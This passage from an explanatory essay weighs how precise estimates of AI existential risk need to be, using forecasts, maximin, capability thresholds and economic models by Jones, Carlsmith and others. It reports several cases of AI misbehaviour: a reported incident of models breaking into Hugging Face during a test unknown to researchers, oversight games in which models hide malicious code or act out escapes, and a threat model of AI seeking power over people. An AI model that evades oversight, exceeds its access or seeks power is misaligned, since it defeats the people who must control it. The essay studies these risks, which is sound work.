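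Freitas-Groff's range includes both Nanda's 1% threshold for choosing a career and the 5% that Elmore considers ample reason to seek a pause. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, a pause that eliminated it would save an expected 800,000 of the people now alive, and even a short delay to medical progress could cause more deaths than that. If the risk is 1 in 6, the same pause would save an expected 1.3 billion. The medians from the 2022 tournament also fall on both sides of Nanda's threshold, with the superforecasters' below it and the AI experts' above it.

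Cheap measures pass a cost-benefit test at nearly all of these estimates. Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, their $10 billion for AI only has to lower the risk by 0.0015 percentage points over a decade. The superforecasters' median is about 0.05% per decade, so the money would have to remove about 3% of the risk. The required reduction becomes implausible only near the bottom of Freitas-Groff's range. At 1 in 10,000 over fifty years, the money would have to remove three-quarters of the risk.

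### Why poorly understood risks look large

Part of the concern about AI may come from how little anyone knows about it. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) observes that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyze, and he argues that reasonable people would do the same.

Suppose someone hears about a few plausible threats and gives each a 10% chance of being a major risk, one that leads to disaster unless people prevent it. Good evidence about any of these threats would then have a 90% chance of being reassuring. Climate researchers have temperature records, tested models and evidence of how species survived earlier changes, so they can often rule out the worst possibilities. Garfinkel thought researchers studying AI risk had only loose analogies, ambiguous concepts and experiments on systems that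 might be very different from future ones. Evidence this weak would leave the person's estimate for AI near 10%.

He compares this to two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of always paying and a 90% chance of never paying. One has a model number, so the player calls the manufacturer and probably learns that it never pays. The player should then prefer the other machine, which has no markings and still has a 10% chance of paying, although the two looked equally good at first.

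It would be a mistake to lower an estimate now just because later evidence will probably lower it. If evidence has a 90% chance of reducing a credence of 10% to zero and a 10% chance of raising it to 100%, the average of the possible results is still 10%. Similarly, 3% could be a fair estimate for asteroid 2024 YR4 even though it was always likely to fall to zero. Garfinkel concludes that people may be right to focus on AI even if they will probably look too worried in hindsight.

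A rough estimate depends heavily on the starting figure. One commenter on *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* thought a vague sense of danger justifies far less than 10%. If there is a 99% chance that evidence will lower the estimate to 1%, and a 1% chance that it will raise it to certainty, the right figure today is about 2%. Garfinkel replied that he meant only the few most plausible threats. Overpopulation must have seemed like one in the 1960s and 1970s, when many experts feared it. He would start below 1% for the collapse of honeybees. Another commenter thought a technology more powerful than people might justify starting at 50%.

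As with the shepherd boy's shouts, a few past false alarms don't show that 10% was too high. But if evidence barely changes anyone's estimate, those estimates mostly reflect where people started. Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same about the forecasting tournament, and conclude that a government shouldn't impose burdens on the basis of a starting point that other reasonable people don't share. Garfinkel's argument is about what a person should do given their own credence, so both arguments could be right.

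### Maximin

Tokson suggests *maximin* as a way to act without a probability. Under this rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He argues that the rule favors regulating AI early, because waiting for better figures could end in catastrophe.

This doesn't follow for regulation that only makes a catastrophe less likely. If the $10 trillion disaster in the earlier example happened despite the mild measure, the government would also have lost the $10 billion it spent on it. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, however unlikely they are, so it favors doing nothing. It can support a measure that rules out the disaster, but Tokson applies it to basic safety rules such as California's proposed SB 1047, which he calls a small step in the right direction.

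In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to situations that meet three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. People must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and find some possible outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the condition about probabilities is met, but the condition about gains is harder to meet. People content with the world as it is may care little about what advanced AI could add, while a patient with an incurable disease may care about that more than anything else. Calling a threat realistic also requires judging that it is more likely than an alien invasion. Using maximin therefore still requires a version of premise 2, though a much weaker one.

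Cass Sunstein argues in *Maximin* (2020) that following the maximin rule would usually make people worse off, because regulators would give up large benefits to avoid remote dangers. A person who followed it strictly would never get into a car. He adds that some technologies have a small or unknown chance of a miracle, the opposite of a worst case, and that maximin gives this chance no weight. A ban on AI could also have a terrible worst case, such as a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop. Sunstein accepts that maximin can make sense when nobody can assign probabilities and the worst case is catastrophic, but he sees a problem if removing the danger would be very expensive or would eliminate very large gains. Cowen and others who expect great benefits from AI would say that both are true of a pause.

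### Acting when a capability appears

Governments and companies can also decide in advance what evidence would make them act. A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a developer must have particular safeguards in place or stop. One example is the ability to give someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. Testers can check existing models for this ability, but they have no way to test whether an estimate of p(doom) is correct.

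Narayanan and Kapoor are more sympathetic to forecasts of measurable milestones, because forecasters can build up a track record on them, but they warn that the milestones have to be meaningful. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, but the question defined this by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it had little relevance to policy.

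Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare capability thresholds with risk thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold might state that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack above a certain size by more than a set amount. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because risk is what people care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies choose risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They would give risk thresholds a larger role if risk estimates became more reliable.

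Under this scheme somebody still has to judge how much danger a given ability creates. That is easier than estimating p(doom), because an analyst can study how many people have tried to make such weapons and what stopped them. But the scheme works best for misuse by people. For a system that might escape human control, there are no past attempts to study.

Testers may also be unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against theft of the model and against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company applied them because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold requiring them, though it had not established that it had. This cautious approach was practical because the safeguards were far less burdensome than withholding the model would have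 been.

Acting on observed abilities also works only if the warning comes before the harm and developers keep control of the tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test without the researchers running it knowing, according to insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents took part. A developer that waits for a test to reveal a dangerous ability therefore needs some safeguards in place before the test begins.

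## What detailed quantitative models add

A developer also has to decide how many safeguards to have and how much to pay for them. People who build detailed models of AI risk think most decisions about it are about how much to do. A government chooses how much to spend on safety research, and a company chooses how many months to test a system before releasing it. The best amount usually rises gradually with the risk, so no one can work it out from knowing only that the risk is above some threshold.

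### How much to spend on safety

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, works out what share of its income a society should spend on making AI safer. He assumes that a single disaster might kill everyone in ten years' time, and that until then people can spend money to make it less likely. The best share to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = ηδV.

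Here δ is the probability of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. The effectiveness of safety spending is η (eta), the percentage by which the risk falls when that spending rises by 1%. So spending on safety divided by spending on everything else should equal the product of these three quantities.

Jones values a life at $10 million, which is close to the figure American agencies use and about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a 1% risk and a cautious η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

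This is only a rough guide, because η and the remaining risk both change as people spend more. For a fuller answer, Jones assumes that half of the risk would remain however much people spent, and that spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of the rest. The table gives the best share of GDP to spend each year under those assumptions. Jones calculated the shares for 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and the others follow from his formula.

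| Risk over ten years if nobody spends anything | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% |
| 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 10% | 40% |

This is good evidence for the modellers, because a government that knew only that the risk was at least 0.3% could not tell whether to spend 3% of GDP or 40%. But the model also has a threshold, a risk of about 0.24%, below which even the first dollar would be better spent on something else. And above 1%, ten times the risk justifies only two and a half times the spending.

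None of these figures include future generations. If people today cared about one future generation as large as their own, the best share at a 1% risk would rise from 15.8% to 29.5%.

In the United States, 15.8% of GDP is more than $4 trillion a year. Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%, though he adds that there is little sense that this was the right amount.

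The model's weakest assumption is how much the spending would reduce the risk, since nobody has data on what trillions of dollars of safety research would achieve. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk instead of half, the best share at a 1% risk falls to 7.2%. Jones also ran ten million simulations, varying the effectiveness of spending, the value of life, and the risk, which ranged from 0% to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1%, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or the money did little to reduce it. To set this budget well, a government would need to study the effectiveness of safety research at least as urgently as the probability of disaster.

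### Breaking the risk into steps

Jones calls his 1% a reasonable benchmark but doesn't derive it. Other modellers try to calculate the probability from estimates of its components. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He gives each step a credence assuming the earlier ones have happened, so multiplying the credences gives the probability that all six happen.

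| Step | Credence | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals, at a price worth paying | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems with the right goals is much harder than building ones with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems with the wrong goals seek power over people in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
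| This grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported a total of about 5%. The summary *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* notes that he raised it to more than 10% a year later. Spread evenly over the decades to 2070, the estimate rises from roughly 1% to 2% per decade. In Jones's model, this would raise the best level of spending from about 16% of GDP to 23%.

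The steps make an estimate much easier to criticize. An engineer who thinks it will be fairly easy to give AI systems the right goals might put the third step at 10%, which lowers the total to 1.3%. The steps also show where a measure would help. If better monitoring halved the chance that a rogue system could spread its power to the whole world, it would halve the total.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, show why a total alone can mislead. They use four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that its goals start out right but go wrong later and nobody can correct them (p₄). Then

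p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is 19%. If AI is certain to arrive and 80% likely to take over, but the last two probabilities are 10% each, p(doom) is 15%. The two cases have similar totals but call for different policies. In the first, three-quarters of takeovers end in doom, so preventing a takeover is plainly worthwhile. In the second, about four-fifths of takeovers go well, and people who prevented one would probably be giving up enormous prosperity. Growiec and Prettner chose these numbers for illustration, and say that nobody had yet asked experts for their own estimates.

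### Too many steps, or too few

People who prefer a rough threshold reply that splitting a risk into steps can produce an overall estimate that looks rigorous but is badly wrong. Yudkowsky describes one way this happens, the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many things that must all happen, gives each a respectable probability, and multiplies them to get a low one. Ten steps at 80% each give about 11%, even if the person would have judged the outcome quite likely before splitting it up.

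In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith agrees that this is a problem, but says that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. As a partial check, he added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises and also in a form that argues for the opposite conclusion.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks how humanity might fall into a catastrophe rather than how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The review argues that this framing leads people to underestimate the risk. If safety requires five things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of safety is 33%. Someone who calls each step "likely, but not certain" will therefore estimate a low risk when the steps lead to disaster and a high risk when they lead to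 safety.

Detailed models can also omit ways that a risk could come about. Carlsmith estimates only the risk from AI systems that seek power, so his total excludes the risk of a terrorist using AI to design a virus. Even for power-seeking systems, his conclusion could come true if one of his steps were false. A chain of steps gives the probability of only one scenario, so if that figure is right, the total risk is at least as high.

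The last digit of such a total also means very little. Raising each of the first five credences by about 15%, for instance from 40% to 46%, would double Carlsmith's 5%, and nobody can tell a 40% chance of such an event from a 46% one. Carlsmith's revision could therefore reflect a large discovery about one step or slightly more pessimism about all of them.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR), on which Englander worked, tried to include what simple chains leave out. It grew from Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. The team reviewed the literature, talked to experts and built a software map of hypotheses, with links showing which beliefs affect which others. For example, someone who expects AI to improve suddenly will also expect fewer warnings before a disaster. The map can represent this connection, unlike a list of separate steps.

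Two people with very different overall estimates can use the map to follow the links back to the belief they disagree about. The map is much less useful for producing one trustworthy number, because every link needs its own probability and most would be guesses.

### Ranges instead of single figures

Alex Bates's essay *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022) keeps Carlsmith's steps but replaces the single credence for each step with a range of values from a survey. A computer picks a value for each step, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Most results are low, but a few are very high.

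For example, suppose a disaster requires six steps, and each has a chance of either 10% or 90%, with no way to tell which. Using the average of 50% for every step gives a total risk of 1.6%. But there are 64 equally likely combinations of high and low values, and the median risk among them is only 0.07%. In one combination, all six values are high and the risk is 53%.

The average over all 64 combinations is still 1.6%, and more than half of it comes from the worst one. Reporting the middle result as "the risk" would understate the expected loss more than twentyfold. The ranges show that research able to rule out the worst combination might be very valuable, though they don't change a decision that has to be made today.

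All this assumes that the errors are independent, so that a low value at one step doesn't make a low value at the next more likely. This is probably false for AI. A person who has underestimated how hard AI is to control has probably set the probabilities too low for several of Carlsmith's steps. If all six values in the example were high together or low together, the average risk would be 27% instead of 1.6%, even though the range for each step would be the same. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones have occurred, but those estimates can still share a mistake.

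### Calculating the Compton constant

An experiment can sometimes replace a guess about one step in a model. In 2025 Max Tegmark called on AI developers to calculate the Compton constant, the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligent system, before building one.

Tegmark had just worked on a model of part of this problem. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies the plan of using trusted, weaker AI systems to supervise untrusted, stronger ones. The researchers had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it. In one game, a model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects the code. From the results, they gave each model separate chess-style ratings for attack and defense.

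They then calculated how often a chain of checks would succeed, with a trusted system checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Adding checks narrows the gap between each system and the next but creates more chances to fail, and the best number of checks depends on the game. For an overall gap of 400 rating points, at which the weaker of two chess players could expect about one point from eleven games, the calculated success rate was 52% in a debating game and between 9% and 14% in the other three games.

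Unlike most estimates of p(doom), these figures rest on experiments that others can repeat. They are still far from a Compton constant. The games are crude, and in one of them the models only act out an escape while another model judges whether it worked. A failure of supervision also leads to disaster only if the stronger system tries to do harm and no other safeguard stops it. If a company reported a Compton constant to two decimal places, that precision would hide many such judgments.

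The rough result is enough for some decisions. Engels and colleagues mention the American limit for reactor core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 per year. A supervision method that fails between 48% and 91% of the time is so far from any such standard that a developer shouldn't rely on it alone, whichever figure is more accurate.

### Growth against extinction

The models so far treat AI only as a danger, although people build it for its benefits. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs the two against each other. In his simplest version, each year of using advanced AI makes people g richer and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. It is worth continuing as long as

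δ × v(c) < g,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, Jones puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year, people should start using it only if the yearly risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less need of extra money. At some point the risk is no longer worth taking. How soon that happens depends on *risk aversion*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption is equally good. Above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life, and with Jones's numbers and a risk aversion of 2, Americans are already six-sevenths of the way there.

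The table shows how long people should use AI that brings 10% growth, and the total extinction risk they would run. Jones gives the rows for 1% and 2%, and the others come from his formula.

| Yearly risk | Risk aversion 1: years of use | Total risk | Risk aversion 2: years of use | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1% |
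| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

With a risk aversion of 1 and a yearly risk of 1%, society should accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If the yearly risk is 2%, it should never start. Jones made up both risks for illustration, and notes that any honest range for the true figure would include them. So in this model a more precise probability matters a great deal to someone with low risk aversion, and less to someone with higher risk aversion, because the total risk worth taking is then small in every row.

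In a second version, people face the whole risk at once when they start using AI. If U₀ is the value of the future without AI and U₁ its value with AI that turns out to be safe, the gamble is worth taking when

δ < 1 − U₀/U₁.

This is the reverse of an action threshold, since it gives the probability below which people should go ahead. Jones calculates it for AI that raises yearly growth from 2% to 10%, AI that makes everyone infinitely rich, and AI that brings 10% growth and halves the death rate.

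| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For people with a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because they already have most of the wellbeing that wealth can provide. The benefit of living longer has no such limit. Jones assumes that people discount the future by 1% a year and have a 1% yearly chance of dying, which makes a life worth 50 discounted years. Halving the chance of dying raises this to 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is as good as 50 years for certain, so people could accept a 25% risk of extinction for the medical benefits alone.

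Jones therefore gives supporters of rapid AI development a serious argument based on the same concern for human life as the case for caution. The argument depends on AI immediately halving the death rate, which is very optimistic. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. As he acknowledges, many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk.

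### How one assumption changes the limit

Growiec and Prettner ask nearly the same question as Jones but reach a far more cautious answer. In their main case, AI raises yearly growth from 1.75% to 30%, and people discount the future by 3% a year. The table gives the highest risk of immediate extinction that would be worth taking under these assumptions.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk |
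|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 1 in 87,000 |

They prefer a risk aversion of 1.5, which they think fits most of the evidence on individual behavior. They conclude that society should avoid building such AI unless it is "almost" completely safe. With a value of 2, their limit is more than 4,000 times stricter than Jones's 4.9%, even though they assume three times as much growth.

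Most of this gap comes from an assumption about how good life is today. Growiec and Prettner count a life as worth nothing when consumption falls to the minimum for survival, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones's figure of 6 years is much better supported because it comes from what people pay to reduce real risks. If Growiec and Prettner's main case used his figure with everything else unchanged, the highest acceptable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 16%.

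Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay to remove the risk altogether. With a risk aversion of 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Since the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, they call the underinvestment "colossal". They may well be right, but this calculation can't establish it alone, because no available spending is certain to remove the risk, and people might sensibly pay nothing for a measure that doesn't work. Jones's spending model is a better guide because it includes how effectively spending reduces the risk.

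Discounting has strange effects in these models too. In their main case, Growiec and Prettner find that people should accept AI that is certain to kill everyone, if it does so at least 196 years after taking over. At a 3% discount rate, a year of life that far in the future counts for about 1/350 as much as a year today. Many people would refuse to accept such AI whatever the model's results, and they would then have to reject the discount rate as well.

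### The cost of delay

Both comparisons are between using AI now and never using it. People could instead wait until it is safer, and Jones mentions in his conclusion that this may be the best choice. A one-sided threshold leaves out the harm from waiting, including the deaths that AI could have prevented in the meantime.

On Jones's figures, if AI would halve a death rate of 1% a year, an extra 0.5% of the population would die for each year of delay. Measured by lives saved among people now alive, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least half a percentage point.

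The full model also includes the growth lost through delay. The table shows how much a five-year delay would have to lower the risk to be worthwhile. It uses the model's formulas and assumes that AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate, with a risk aversion of 2.

| Risk if people use AI now | Risk after five years must be below |
|---|---|
| 3% | No reduction is enough |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 7.6% |
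| 20% | 18.7% |

The higher the risk, the smaller the safety improvement needed to justify a pause. Waiting postpones a gamble, and a gamble with a 20% chance of extinction is worth much less than one with a 5% chance. At about 29% the gamble is worth nothing, so waiting loses nothing. Two people who agree about how much safer AI would become in five years could therefore disagree about a pause only because one puts the present risk at 5% and the other at 20%.

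Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* extends Jones's model by letting society pause to work on safety and by assuming that the economy can also grow without advanced AI. The second change weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people who turn down AI give up less. In an August 2025 correction, Houlden found that some pauses are worth making.

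Delay matters much less relative to extinction if future generations count. A five-year pause means that people in later centuries get the benefits of AI five years later, while extinction means that they never live. When Jones gives the future much more weight, however, the acceptable risk for AI that halves the death rate rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. This result assumes that humanity must gamble now or give up longer lives forever. If people can have safer AI or better medicine a few decades later, giving the future more weight is a reason to wait.

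### Where a better probability changes the answer

Each of these models produces its own thresholds, some of which are listed in the table. The spending results use Jones's main assumptions, and the other results use a risk aversion of 2.

| Conclusion | Holds when the risk is |
|---|---|
| Spend at least 1% of GDP a year on safety | Above 0.26% over ten years |
| Spend at least 5% of GDP a year on safety | Above 0.37% over ten years |
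| Never use AI that only brings 10% growth | Above 4.9% |
| Wait five years to halve the risk from AI that also halves the death rate | Above 5.6% |
| Never use that AI, even if waiting won't help | Above 29% |

Most published estimates of the risk are high enough to justify spending. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median of 3% by 2100, or about 0.4% per decade, which is just enough to justify spending 5% of GDP. The superforecasters' median was about 0.05% per decade, and at that level the best amount to spend is zero.

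Even at that figure, a small research budget could be worthwhile. Jones's assumptions imply that the first $10 billion would remove only about 1/8,000 of the risk, far less than the 3% that Shulman and Thornley's calculation requires. But early research may well achieve far more per dollar than a program costing trillions, since the first researchers can pursue the most promising ideas. The models therefore support some spending over a wider range of probabilities than they support Jones's huge totals.

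The conclusions about waiting and about never using AI are much less secure. Two of the thresholds are close to 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, so raising the estimated probability from 4% to 7% would reverse both conclusions. The modellers are right that a rough figure isn't enough in these cases. But a better estimate wouldn't settle the matter on its own, because halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%, and replacing one assumption about the value of life raised Growiec and Prettner's limit from 0.28% to 16%. That assumption matters about as much as the disagreement among the middle half of the AI experts in the tournament.
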